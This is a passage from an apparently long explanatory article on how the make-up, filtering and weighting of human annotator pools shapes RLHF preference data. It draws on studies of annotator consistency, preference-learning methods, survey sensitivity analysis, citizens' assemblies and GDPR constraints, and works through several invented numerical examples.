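Quotas and population weights can't correct for how tired or upset annotators are, because no census provides a target for either. The developer would have to change the working conditions, or record what each annotator had recently seen and how long they had been working. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the datasets available to outside researchers usually lack this information.

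### When quality control selects on values

Developers also change the make-up of a pool after collection when they remove annotators whose judgements seem unreliable. There are good reasons to do this. One PRISM participant rated the same exchange, a "Hello" followed by an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. But if unreliable annotators also tend to hold different views from the rest, removing them selects people on a dimension that nobody recorded.

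In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined this with the PluriHarms data, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each annotator, they divided the variance of the ratings within a theme by the variance expected in a random set of that annotator's ratings. A ratio well below 1 means the annotator rated prompts on the same theme similarly. A ratio near 1 means the theme made no difference.

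The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. Across all annotators, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. A filter that keeps only consistent annotators would therefore produce a pool that is stricter about harm.

The paper's headline figures somewhat overstate the effect of such a filter. The 13 points are the difference between the two halves, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the whole pool's average by only about half as much. The paper also reports that filtering reverses the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the prompt was harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half reversed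 the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two counts. If so, removing the less consistent half would reverse about 11% of the verdicts, which is still a substantial change for a routine quality check.

Ghafouri and colleagues tried to predict annotators' inconsistency from ethnicity, sex, age, education, income, politics, religion and several psychological and behavioural measures, and none was a significant predictor at the 5% level. With only 97 annotators in that analysis, they may have missed small effects. But a demographic table of the consistent half would probably look much like one of the whole pool, and weighting on any of those characteristics would leave most of the shift in place.

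It is less clear that the filter removes bad judgements. PluriHarms contains mild and severe prompts on the same theme, so an annotator who distinguishes between them will give varied ratings within that theme. The "inconsistent" half may therefore include attentive people who excuse the milder prompts, which would also help explain why this half was more permissive. The researchers leave open whether filtering or weighting by consistency improves a reward model.

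OpenAI required annotators to agree with its researchers, and Anthropic preferred workers whose writing its staff liked. Both criteria could have filtered annotators by their values in the same way. A developer that kept the rejected annotators' judgements can compare them with those of the annotators who stayed to see whether the screening moved the average on particular topics.

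## How can a left-out dimension be found?

Suppose 55% of a pool prefer answer 1 to answer 2. Every annotator might have a 55% chance of choosing answer 1, or half might have an 80% chance and the other half a 30% chance. If each person votes once, both pools produce the same data, but only in the second does it matter who took part. If the half that likes answer 1 makes up 20% of the target population, the share choosing answer 1 in that population is 40%, and the majority prefers answer 2.

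### Two answers from the same person

A second, similar pair can tell the two pools apart. If everyone leans the same way, the share choosing answer 1 both times is 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.30. If there are two camps, it is 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.365. In general,

share choosing answer 1 both times = (average leaning)² + variance of leanings between people

The variance here is 0.0625, which is the difference between the two results before rounding. With 1,000 people, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so a six-point difference would be visible. With 100 people, the margin is about nine points, so the difference could easily go unnoticed.

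The test measures how much people differ, but it can't distinguish two camps from a smooth spread of opinion with the same variance, which would also give 0.365. It also doesn't identify what divides people. Someone who always picks the longer answer, or the one on the left, will choose consistently for reasons unrelated to values. The developer should therefore randomise the order of the answers and keep their lengths similar.

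Annotators also contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in PRISM where one participant had rated two nearly identical exchanges, and in 20% of them the scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, about 17% of annotators' paired harm ratings for paraphrased prompts differed by more than 30 points. This inconsistency can hide a real division. If everyone in the two-camp pool clicked at random a fifth of the time, the excess over the one-camp result would shrink from about six points to four.

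### Asking about attitudes

A developer who suspects that a particular dimension was left out can ask annotators about it. The questions should come from a survey of a random sample of the population, such as the General Social Survey, and should keep the same wording and answer options so that the developer can compare the pool's answers with the survey's.

The comparison should use the weighted pool. *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights* (Hartman and Huang, 2022) gives the example of political interest. It predicts both who answers polls and what they say, but pollsters rarely weight by it because they lack population figures. If age and education largely explain political interest, weighting by those two variables corrects most of the imbalance, and only the part they leave unexplained can still bias the result.

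The product formula for a skewed pool then gives the error on a particular pair. If 30% of the weighted pool attend religious services every week, compared with 20% of the population, and attenders are 30 percentage points more likely than non-attenders to choose the cautious answer about assisted dying, the error is 0.10 × 0.30, or three percentage points.

This method gives the clearest result, a named characteristic with a known population share, but it can find only characteristics the developer thought to ask about. The benchmark may also be out of date, and people may describe their religion or politics differently to an interviewer than on a work platform.

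### Reweighting with and without a variable

Once the developer knows which annotators have a characteristic and what share of the target population has it, they can weight the data with and without that characteristic, keeping the other variables the same, and count the pairs on which the majority choice changes. In the invented example below, 20% of the pool are religious, compared with 40% of the target population.

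| Topic of the pair | Religious people choosing answer 1 | Others choosing answer 1 | Without religion in the weights | With religion in the weights | Majority changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted dying | 80% | 45% | 52.0% | 59.0% | No |
| Faith schools | 70% | 43% | 48.4% | 53.8% | Yes |
| Job rejection | 53% | 49% | 49.8% | 50.6% | Yes |
| Spreadsheets | 60% | 60% | 60.0% | 60.0% | No |

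A count of reversals would include the job rejection pair, where the share moved by less than a point, and omit assisted dying, where it moved by seven. The developer should therefore also record the size of each shift, since reward models learn from the shares.

The calculation needs many judgements of the same pair. Each shared prompt in Community Alignment has at least ten annotators, but a group of ten might include only two religious people, and doubling their weight will reverse some majorities by chance. To estimate how many, the developer can shuffle the religion labels among annotators and repeat the calculation. If the real labels reverse 60 majorities and shuffled labels reverse 55 on average, religion has made little detectable difference.

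Correlated variables can hide each other's influence. If religiosity and politics are closely related, dropping either one may change almost nothing because the other still captures most of the same variation. Dropping both would reveal their influence.

### Inferring disagreement from the choices

Some methods look for hidden differences without being told what they are. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved the Borda result, also proposed distributional preference learning (DPL), in which the reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores. In the simpler of two versions, the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s:

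P(annotator chooses answer 1) = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For a single pair, a result of 55% could come from either a small gap between narrow ranges or a larger gap between wide ones, so the model has to learn the widths from how answers do against many rivals. An answer that often loses to weak rivals but also often beats strong ones will get a wide range.

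Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise the result as r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers' mean scores. Hidden context accounts for the rest. They tested this on Anthropic's preference data, where some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The models received no information about which instruction applied to each comparison.

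| Training data | r², bell-curve version | r², version with fixed score levels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions correctly showed more hidden context in the combined data. But they gave very different r² values for the same helpfulness data, so r² is useful for comparing datasets under one version, and a single value means little on its own.

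DPL can use anonymous data, but this limits what it can find. An answer's range widens when people disagree or when each person is undecided. The hidden context in the test was an instruction, so the experiment doesn't show that DPL can detect a difference between kinds of people. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend reading the answers with wide ranges to work out why the ranges are wide.

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) describe variational preference learning (VPL) in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. One network turns several choices from each annotator into a short list of numbers, z, which the reward model uses as an extra input when scoring answers. Training penalises z for departing from a standard distribution, so z should carry information about a person only if that improves predictions.

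The researchers tested VPL on simulated users because they knew of no large, realistic dataset of diverse preferences. Each user belonged to a type that cared about one quality, such as helpfulness or honesty, and chose the answer that scored higher on it. They removed pairs of answers on which all the types agreed. With GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, VPL predicted choices much better than a standard reward model or DPL, and z fell into clusters that matched the two types. VPL kept an advantage even when a quarter of the choices used to infer z were wrong.

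*Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models and got a very different result. The table shows the percentage of choices each method predicted correctly. The two studies' standard models scored differently, so the rows are comparable only within a study.

| Study and model | User types | Standard | DPL | VPL | Kim and Kim's method |
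|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poddar and colleagues, GPT-2 | 2 | 49.8 | 49.6 | 74.8 | – |
| Poddar and colleagues, GPT-2 | 4 | 53.5 | 52.9 | 61.5 | – |
| Kim and Kim, Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 62.6 | 62.7 | 62.7 | 63.7 |
| Kim and Kim, Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 57.4 | 57.7 | 57.1 | 62.2 |

With four types, VPL's z was the same for every user at every penalty strength tested, so the model predicted choices from the answers alone, as a standard reward model does. With two types, z varied between users in the run shown here, but VPL's predictions were still no better than the standard model's.

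Kim and Kim's remedy also provides a check. They reverse all of a person's choices to create an imaginary annotator with opposite tastes, then train the network to give the two annotators opposite values of z. This prevented the failure in all their tests. If a network gives both annotators the same z, then z contains nothing about what the person prefers.

When VPL finds no hidden groups, the cause may therefore be a failed model rather than a uniform pool. Real annotators are also likely to be harder to sort than these simulated users, since they differ by degrees and on many qualities at once. Even when VPL works, z is a list of numbers, so the developer has to interpret it by comparing it with annotators' recorded characteristics or reading the choices that separate people with different values of z. Sorensen and colleagues' value profiles avoid this step by summarizing each annotator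 in words.

### Describing what the choices turn on

Another approach starts from the answers. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analysed seven preference datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. They converted the two answers in each pair into numerical summaries of their meaning and took the difference. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each difference with a few features from a larger set, here about four out of 32. GPT-5 examined pairs where a feature was strong and described the feature in words, for example as using emojis or refusing the request. Finally, they used regression to find which features predicted the annotators' choices, after adjusting for length.

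This separates what a dataset could reveal from what its annotators preferred. The answers in PRISM differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question, while those in Community Alignment differed more in content and values.

To find response features that divide people, Movva and colleagues used a model that let each feature's effect on preferences vary between annotators in the Community Alignment dataset. The most divisive feature by far was writing in paragraphs instead of bulleted lists. Most people disliked paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred them. The spread of a feature's effect across annotators is more useful than its average for finding left-out dimensions, because two opposing camps can produce an average of zero. The researchers also found features whose effect varied with annotators' country, gender or politics, which links a disagreement to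 a possible stratification variable.

The descriptions need checking against the data. In Community Alignment, an emphasis on environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that this was probably because sustainability had nothing to do with the users' questions. Hostility to environmentalism was a less likely reason, since three quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning.

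The features also captured only about two thirds of a reward model's improvement over guessing, so they missed some of what drives people's choices. Movva and colleagues still found over 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), an earlier method that asks a language model to propose principles to explain the choices.

*Feedback Forensics* (2025) measures personality traits across datasets. Annotators in PRISM favoured polite answers (a strength of 0.15), while votes from a public chatbot arena showed almost no preference for them (0.01). This contrast could point to a difference between the two pools, but the prompts and answers also differ between the datasets.

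### How strong would an omitted variable have to be?

A developer who has found nothing can still ask how easily something unseen could reverse a result. Hartman and Huang compare the actual weights, w, with the ideal weights, w*, which would also account for the omitted variable. Both average 1. The error in the weighted result is

bias = ρ × √(var(Y) × var(w) × R² / (1 − R²))

Y is each person's choice, coded as 1 or 0, and var(Y) and var(w) come from the pool's own data. R² and ρ are unknown. R² is the share of the variance in the ideal weights that comes from the error in the actual weights, w − w*. ρ is the correlation between that error and people's choices, and it plays a role similar to the correlation in Meng's identity.

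In the invented pair about a medical app, 70% of a mostly young pool preferred the confident answer, and 66% did after weighting by age. The variance of the choices is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the variance of the weights is 0.56. The omitted variable would have to cause an error of 16 points to bring the share down to 50%. The table shows how large ρ would have to be for that, and gives the same figures for a closer pair, where the share was 50% before weighting and 52% after.

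| R² | ρ needed to reverse the 66% result | ρ needed to reverse the 52% result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.11 |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.03 |

In that example, the omitted variable was trust in technology, and we can calculate its true strength as an R² of 0.48 and a ρ of 0.34. These values produce the 11-point error found earlier, but at that R², ρ would have to be 0.49 to reverse the result. A variable with only a fraction of that strength would reverse the result for the closer pair.

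A real developer doesn't know these values. Hartman and Huang suggest using recorded variables as benchmarks. A developer can leave education out of the weights, for example, and calculate the resulting R² and ρ. If an omitted variable would have to be several times as strong as education to reverse the result, the result is fairly secure, unless there is reason to suspect something that strong. They illustrate the method with polls from the 2020 American election. In North Carolina, the weighted poll had Trump ahead by only 0.4 points, so even a weak omitted variable could have changed the predicted winner.

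*Sensitivity analysis for survey weights*, the guide to the senseweight software package for these calculations, uses the term "killer confounder" for a variable strong enough to change a conclusion. It also summarises how strong a variable must be to do this in a single number, which a developer could use to rank thousands of pairs from most to least fragile.

The formula must change for a pool that recruiters matched by quotas, because everyone in it has the same weight, which makes var(w) zero and R² 1. Such a pool may still need correcting. Hartman and Huang give a second version for this case, bias = ρ × √(var(Y) × var(w*)), which requires the developer to guess how much the ideal weights would vary.

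The analysis is simpler if the pool's records include the variable and only its population share is unknown, because the developer can try a range of shares. In the medical app example, 80% of people with high trust and 30% of the others prefer the confident answer. If T is the share of the population with high trust, the share that prefers the confident answer is 30% + 50% × T. The confident answer loses only if T is below 40%, and the developer can judge whether a share that low is plausible.

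### When an inferred group can have a population share

Suppose VPL or a similar method sorts 70% of annotators into one group and 30% into another. These percentages don't measure the groups' shares of the population, because people in one group may have been more likely to sign up. If only the annotators' own choices define the groups, no census or survey can supply those population shares.

One way to estimate the groups' population shares is to predict group membership from characteristics whose population shares are known, such as age and religion. This works only if those characteristics predict membership well, and equally well in the pool and the population. Self-selection into the pool makes the second condition doubtful.

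A developer can more safely define the groups by questions that a random sample has also answered. *VISTA* (2026) infers people's underlying values from a few survey answers. One of its datasets rewrites World Values Survey questions as choices between statements such as "religion is important in my life" and its opposite. If annotators answered the original questions, a developer could sort them and the survey's respondents into groups by the same rule, then use the survey's weights to estimate each group's share of the population.

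Otherwise, the developer can pay a new random sample of people to judge a few of the pairs that best separate the groups. Poddar and colleagues' method chooses informative pairs, and in simulated robot tasks it needed half as many questions to adapt equally well to a user. A short test will put some people in the wrong group, but the developer can correct the group shares if the error rates are known. If the test sorts 80% of each group correctly and places 44% of the sample in group A, group A's true share is (0.44 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 40%.

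The developer should check that the groups also disagree on pairs that weren't used to define them, since people sorted by their choices will always differ on those choices. Paying for a random sample is worthwhile only if the groups prefer different answers on enough pairs that matter.

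## Which variables should a design use, and should attitudes be among them?

The choice of variables depends on why the developer wants other people's judgements. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the developer's own judgement to more cases than its staff have time for, as OpenAI's contractors did for InstructGPT. They can provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can have the authority to settle a matter because they represent the people it affects, as a small legislature does.

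Annotators hired to apply the developer's judgement don't need to match any population, so it makes sense to pick people who agree with the developer. If the aim is to learn what a public thinks, a design can use any variable that brings the result closer to the public's answer, even one that would be an odd basis for political representation, such as how often people use chatbots.

Annotators can also stand in for a product's users. Coyne doesn't treat this as a separate role, but the annotators are still providing evidence about a population, just a different one. The useful variables are then language, what people use the chatbot for, and how often they use it. The company can take the target shares from its own records.

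Annotators must meet stricter conditions to serve as an authority. Coyne argues that they acquire authority only as a random or representative group, and probably only if the developer has agreed to accept their verdict. The stratification variables should then be ones the public would recognise as a fair description of itself. If the developer removes annotators for disagreeing with its staff, the group loses the independence that gave it authority.

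Coyne recommends collecting data separately for different kinds of judgement. The first two columns below follow that advice, and the third adds what it implies for stratification.

| What annotators judge | Role | Consequence for the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the tone should be excited or neutral | Extension, perhaps with evidence of customers' tastes | No strata, or a match to users |
| Whether a medication dose is correct | Evidence of a fact | Choose people for expertise |
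| Whether repeating offensive words from a song is offensive | Evidence of community standards | Match on whatever predicts judgements |
| Whether to say who won the 2020 American election or refuse | Authority | A representative group, matched on variables the public recognises |

The last row is debatable. Coyne accepts that the election question has a factual answer, but thinks refusing to give that answer raises a question of democratic legitimacy. A developer who puts honesty first could reply that no vote should decide whether a chatbot states a well-documented fact.

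### Whom do people regard as their representative?

Research on citizens' assemblies offers some evidence on which variables matter to the public. Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, asked 1,151 people in the United Kingdom to choose which of two invented assembly members would represent them better. Each profile listed seven characteristics (gender, age, ethnicity, disability, education, region and type of area). Profiles for a general assembly also gave the member's party, while those for a climate assembly gave the member's concern about climate change. On each characteristic, a random half of the profiles matched the respondent, so the researchers could measure how much a mismatch reduced a member's chance of being chosen.

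Party mattered most for the general assembly, and climate concern mattered most for the climate assembly. In a second survey, 576 people saw both, and party mattered most, followed by climate concern and then the demographic characteristics. Age and region were generally the most important of these, while disability and type of area mattered little. How much a characteristic mattered also depended on who was judging. For the general assembly, a mismatch in gender lowered a candidate's chance by 12 percentage points among women and 5 among men.

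Each attitude improved predictions even when the other was already included. A simple model that used only the seven demographic characteristics predicted 60% of the choices in the second survey. This rose to 66% with party added, 65% with climate concern added instead, and 69% with both.

The question's wording may have favoured attitudes, since the researchers asked for someone with a similar "background, experiences, and concerns". Respondents could also want an ally on the panel without thinking that quotas on opinion are fair. When the researchers asked what else would help, respondents most often suggested qualities such as listening and openness, which no quota covers.

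### Can other variables stand in for an attitude?

The main argument for stratifying by attitudes is that they are more closely related to annotators' judgements than demographics are, so demographics can't substitute for them. Pew's volunteer samples support this, since political variables reduced bias more than demographics had. Kalayci and colleagues tested the argument for climate concern. They treated their 1,151 respondents as a population, drew 250 panels of 40 under each of four sets of quotas, and compared each panel's mix of concern levels with the population's. The table converts their results into the number of seats that would have to go to someone with a different level of concern for a panel to match the population.

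| Quotas | Average number of misallocated seats, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| None | 3.8 |
| Seven demographic variables | 3.8 |
| Demographics and party | 3.6 |
| Demographics, party and climate concern | 1.4 |

Party quotas hardly reduced the error, even though 69% of Green supporters and only 15% of Reform UK supporters were very concerned. This is roughly what the theory of stratified lotteries predicts. The association between party and concern was 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its square is 0.07, so party quotas should remove about 7% of the variance, or 3% to 4% of the typical error.

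These panels differed from the population only by chance. The same survey's figures show that balancing by party would do little to correct self-selection either. If very concerned people were twice as likely to volunteer as other supporters of the same party, their share would rise from 38% of the population to 55% of the pool. Weighting by party would reduce it only to 53%.

### What citizens' assemblies have done

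Some organisers have set targets for attitudes directly. The Citizens' Assembly on Brexit, convened by academics in 2017, had 50 members, of whom 25 had voted to leave the European Union, 22 to remain and three had not voted. Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, selected members partly by how concerned they were about climate change. People who give up several weekends to discuss the climate probably care about it more than most, and an assembly that included no sceptics would have trouble persuading sceptics outside it.

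Each of those assemblies had one topic and one obvious attitude to balance, so the precedent applies most directly to a dataset on a single subject, such as immigration. A chatbot answers questions on thousands of topics, so a general dataset needs to balance attitudes that matter across many subjects. Religiosity and party are the most likely candidates.

### The case against attitudinal variables

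People's answers about their attitudes can be unstable. The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that many Americans who answered the same policy questions every two years seemed to change sides almost at random, though their party loyalties were much steadier. Unstable answers make weighting less effective at correcting a pool's imbalance. Suppose that 70% of a pool and 50% of the population trust technology, and that one person in ten gives the wrong answer in both the pool and the population survey. Weighting on those answers would lower the share of trusting people in the pool to 58%, correcting only 12 of the 20 points.

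Annotators may also lie. Nobody can check a claim to be conservative, and an annotator may want the work that a quota offers. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, study this problem in assemblies, where volunteers report their own characteristics. In the earlier example of a lottery, a panel of four needed two graduates and two non-graduates from a pool of eight and two. A graduate who pretends not to have a degree raises their chance of a seat from 25% to 67%. LEXIMIN, the algorithm behind the 145-person PRISM panel, is especially vulnerable, because in its effort to raise the lowest chances it can push the chances of people with rare characteristics all the way to 100%. Baharav and Flanigan propose choosing the lottery that minimises

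highest chance / average chance + γ × average chance / lowest chance

where γ sets how much very low chances matter compared with very high ones. In data from real assemblies, this rule came close to the best possible result at both ends. An annotation project has a simpler remedy, which is to ask about attitudes after hiring and use the answers only for weighting. A lie then earns nobody any work.

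Another difficulty is getting current population figures. The United States has regular, large surveys of party and religion. The World Values Survey measures values in dozens of countries, but its rounds are years apart, and attitudes to AI can change faster than that.

The most principled objection to attitude quotas is that they fix in advance the opinions a process is supposed to discover. This is a serious problem for an assembly, whose members meet to reconsider their views. It has less force for annotators, who judge alone, but a version of it still applies. If a poll finds that 60% of the public support assisted dying, and a developer weights annotators to match, any judgement that simply follows that opinion will also come out at 60%, so the annotators add nothing to what the poll already showed.

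These objections apply much more strongly to some attitudes than to others. Party and religious attendance are fairly stable and appear in good American surveys, and stratifying by them doesn't prejudge any particular prompt. Opinions on the prompts' topics are often unstable, and stratifying by them does prejudge the prompts.

### How many variables can a design hold?

Seven variables with five categories each make 5⁷ = 78,125 cells, so a pool of 1,000 people would leave almost 99% of them empty. Designers therefore usually set quotas on each variable separately, which here takes only 35. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) reports that a typical medium-sized assembly has 20 to 30 quotas.

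Like raking, separate quotas can miss combinations of characteristics, and quotas on a few combinations guarantee representation only for those few. In *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation*, Ebadian and Micha (2024) give the example of a panel with joint quotas for gender and race and a separate quota for income, which could still leave out high-income Black women. They propose measuring how similar people are across all their characteristics and giving every sufficiently large cluster of similar people its share of seats. This avoids setting a quota for each combination, but someone still has to decide which characteristics to include in the measure and how much weight to give each one.

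Tight quotas can also conflict. Suppose a panel of ten needs six older people and six non-religious people, and every older person in the pool is religious. Six older members leave only four seats for non-religious people, so no valid panel exists, however many people of each kind have volunteered. With three or more variables, no known method can quickly determine in every case whether a valid panel exists.

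Organisers deal with this by letting a panel differ somewhat from its targets. Sana and colleagues did so, and the largest gap between their panel and its targets was 4.4 percentage points.

The method used to draw a panel also affects its balance on variables that have no quota. De Azevedo and Gölz took 86 real assembly lotteries, removed one variable at a time and calculated how often the resulting panels would still have met the quotas for that variable. In many cases the standard version of LEXIMIN had no chance of meeting them, because it spreads its lottery over a small number of panels. Picking at random from all the panels that met the remaining quotas was more likely to succeed. A developer who draws a panel by lot should therefore prefer a method that chooses among many possible panels.

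### What may a developer ask?

Unless an exception applies, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids processing a special category of data that includes racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, health, and sexual orientation. The category does not include age, sex, education, or how often someone uses a chatbot.

The most obvious exception is explicit consent. People must give it freely and can withdraw it later, and a member state may rule it out for some purposes. Consent is doubtful if people lose work by refusing, so a developer should make these questions optional and pay annotators the same whether or not they answer. Some will decline, and they may differ from those who answer. Another exception covers research and statistics, but it depends on further EU or national law.

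The GDPR still applies after a developer replaces names with code numbers if someone can link the codes to people. Turning each person's answers into a single weight and then deleting the answers would reduce the privacy risk, but nobody could later test a different set of variables. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the special category includes data that reveal a sensitive characteristic indirectly, so a developer can't avoid the rules by inferring the characteristic instead of asking about it. A cluster of annotators that a developer has identified as "the religious ones" would probably fall into the special category.

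The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems process special-category data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but an ordinary chatbot is not usually classed as high-risk. Some countries, including France and Germany, also lack population figures on ethnicity because their censuses don't ask about it.

### Could training for the worst-off group avoid the choice?

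A developer worried that a pool under-represents some group could try to protect every group, whatever its share of the pool. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) trains a separate reward model for each group. At each step, it updates the language model to raise the average reward of whichever group currently has the lowest.

The test used annotators simulated by GPT-4, who belonged to two groups with different tastes. When one group outnumbered the other by ten to one, a single reward model predicted 72% of the larger group's choices and 42% of the smaller group's, which is worse than guessing. A language model trained on that reward model beat the original model 55% of the time by the larger group's standards and 45% by the smaller group's. The MaxMin model beat it 57.5% and 60% of the time. But the MaxMin model seems to have learned from equal numbers of annotators in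 each group, so the fairer comparison is with ordinary training on an equal mix, which scored 56% and 52%.

Group size still matters, because a reward model needs data. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated one of the MaxMin experiments with smaller minorities and found that the two groups fared similarly only once the minority made up about 20% of the annotators. Their method learns a set of features from everyone's judgements and lets the groups differ only in the weight they give each feature. The table shows how well the resulting language models satisfied the simulated minority; higher scores are better.

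| Task | Minority's share of annotators | MaxMin | Shared features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Film reviews | 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Maths problems | 5% | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Maths problems | 20% | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing features helped most when the minority was very small, and on the maths task it did slightly worse than MaxMin at 20%.

Both methods require a group label for each annotator. When there are no labels, Chakraborty and colleagues assign each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrain each model on the choices of its assigned annotators, and repeat. This sorted all their simulated annotators correctly after four rounds, but the researchers had to specify the number of groups, and real people are unlikely to fall into such distinct groups.

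The choice of groups can also determine the result. Suppose a developer picks the style of answer that scores higher with its worst-off group, and a fifth of people at every age are religious. Religious people rate a secular style 3 out of 10 and rate a style that mentions faith where relevant 6. Everyone else rates the two styles 8 and 7. If the groups are age bands, every band gives the secular style an average of 7.0 and the faith-mentioning style 6.8, so the secular style wins. If the groups are religious and non-religious people, the lowest group score is 3 for the secular style and 6 for the faith-mentioning style, so the faith-mentioning style wins. A small group gets this special protection, which can decide the outcome, only if the design names it as a group.

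Even finding the worst-off group is hard. Choices reveal only differences between scores, so they can't show whether one group's scores are lower overall than another's. Mukherjee and colleagues restrict the form of the reward to make the groups comparable. The method then gives a definite answer, but choice data can't confirm it.

### A design for an American chatbot

Suppose a developer wants evidence of how American adults would judge answers on contested subjects such as religion, health and politics, and can afford 3,000 annotators from an online work platform. It first pays a larger group to take a short survey, without telling them which responses lead to more work, and has some of them judge the same pilot pairs of answers.

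A variable has to pass four tests. The pool must differ from the population on it. The groups it defines must differ in their choices by more than randomly shuffled groups do. A recent survey of a random sample must have included the same question. People must be able to answer that question consistently and have little reason to lie. As before, the error from leaving a variable out is the imbalance times the gap in choices. The example below uses invented figures and, for simplicity, treats the variables as unrelated. The developer keeps a variable if omitting it would cause an average error of at least half a point.

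| Characteristic | Pool | Adults | Gap in choices | Error if omitted | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 55 or over | 15% | 40% | 12 points | 3.0 points | Use |
| Has a degree | 60% | 35% | 8 | 2.0 | Use |
| Not White | 35% | 40% | 10 | 0.5 | Use |
| Republican or leaning that way | 30% | 45% | 14 | 2.1 | Use |
| Attends religious services weekly | 14% | 26% | 18 | 2.2 | Use |
| Uses a chatbot every week | 80% | 50% | 7 | 2.1 | Use |
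| Female | 54% | 51% | 3 | 0.1 | Leave out |
| Lives in the South | 36% | 38% | 3 | 0.1 | Leave out |
| Strict moral outlook | 30% | Unknown | 20 | Unknown | Record only |

The Census Bureau publishes population figures for age, education and ethnicity, and Pew's yearly reference survey covers party and religion. Chatbot use changes so quickly that the developer would need a poll from the past few months. The design omits sex, which almost every other design includes, because the pool's shares of men and women are only three points off the population's. Even on prompts where men and women were 30 points apart, the error would be less than one point.

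Weighting on all six chosen variables would reduce the effective sample size from 3,000 to about 820. Age and chatbot use account for most of the loss. If the developer uses the entry survey to set recruitment quotas for those two and weights only on the other four, the effective sample size is about 1,900.

With four age bands, four ethnic groups and three categories for each of the other variables, the design has 1,296 cells and little more than two people per cell. The developer should therefore use raking, which adjusts the weights to match the population totals for each variable separately, and add only the combinations that the pilot shows to matter, such as party within each ethnic group. Moral outlook can't be included in the weights without a population figure, so the developer can only test a range of plausible shares.

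If the developer instead wanted to give the annotators a say in their own right, it should add sex and region back to the variables. Both mattered to the British respondents, and weighting to correct such small imbalances reduces the effective sample by less than 1%. Before seeing the annotators' judgements, the developer would also have to commit to accepting them.

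## How much does the pool matter beside other influences on a model's values?

Choosing the annotators is only one of the decisions that shape what a model learns. The developer also decides how to record and combine their judgements, which model to start from, what else to train it on, and how much of the judging to give to other AI systems.

### Recording and combining the ratings

Ali and colleagues tested some of these decisions with the same toxicity ratings they had used to compare groups of annotators. About three people had rated each answer, and they disagreed on 85% of the answers. The researchers trained models on the full ratings and on six simplified versions. The table shows how far each model's toxicity score fell below the original model's.

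| Training data | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings, five-point scale | 0.242 |
| All ratings, three-point scale | 0.225 |
| Agree or disagree only, neutral ratings dropped | 0.198 |
| Average rating for each answer | 0.229 |
| Majority rating for each answer | 0.158 |
| One person's rating for each answer | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

The figures in the table can't be compared directly with the gap of 0.035 between the models trained on men's and women's ratings, because each compares a trained model with the original, while the 0.035 compares two trained models. When trained models are compared with each other, the gap is 0.084 between keeping all ratings and taking the majority, and 0.044 between the five-point and two-point scales. By that measure, majority voting made more than twice as much difference as the raters' sex, and the choice of scale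 made only slightly more difference than sex did.

These gaps measure different things. The way the ratings were processed mostly affected how much training reduced the toxicity of the models' answers. Changing the annotators can also change which answers count as toxic, and a single toxicity score from GPT-4o-mini is poorly suited to detecting that.

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement between raters carries useful information, which majority voting suppresses. The amount of data also varied, since dropping neutral ratings or contested answers leaves fewer examples. But the average rating did much better than one person's rating, even though both methods keep one label per answer. An average of three ratings is less noisy than one, so it could help even if the raters held the same views. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the benefit of including minority views.

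The training method made a larger difference. On combined ratings of toxicity and emotional awareness, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt, reduced it by 0.020.

### What the starting model brings

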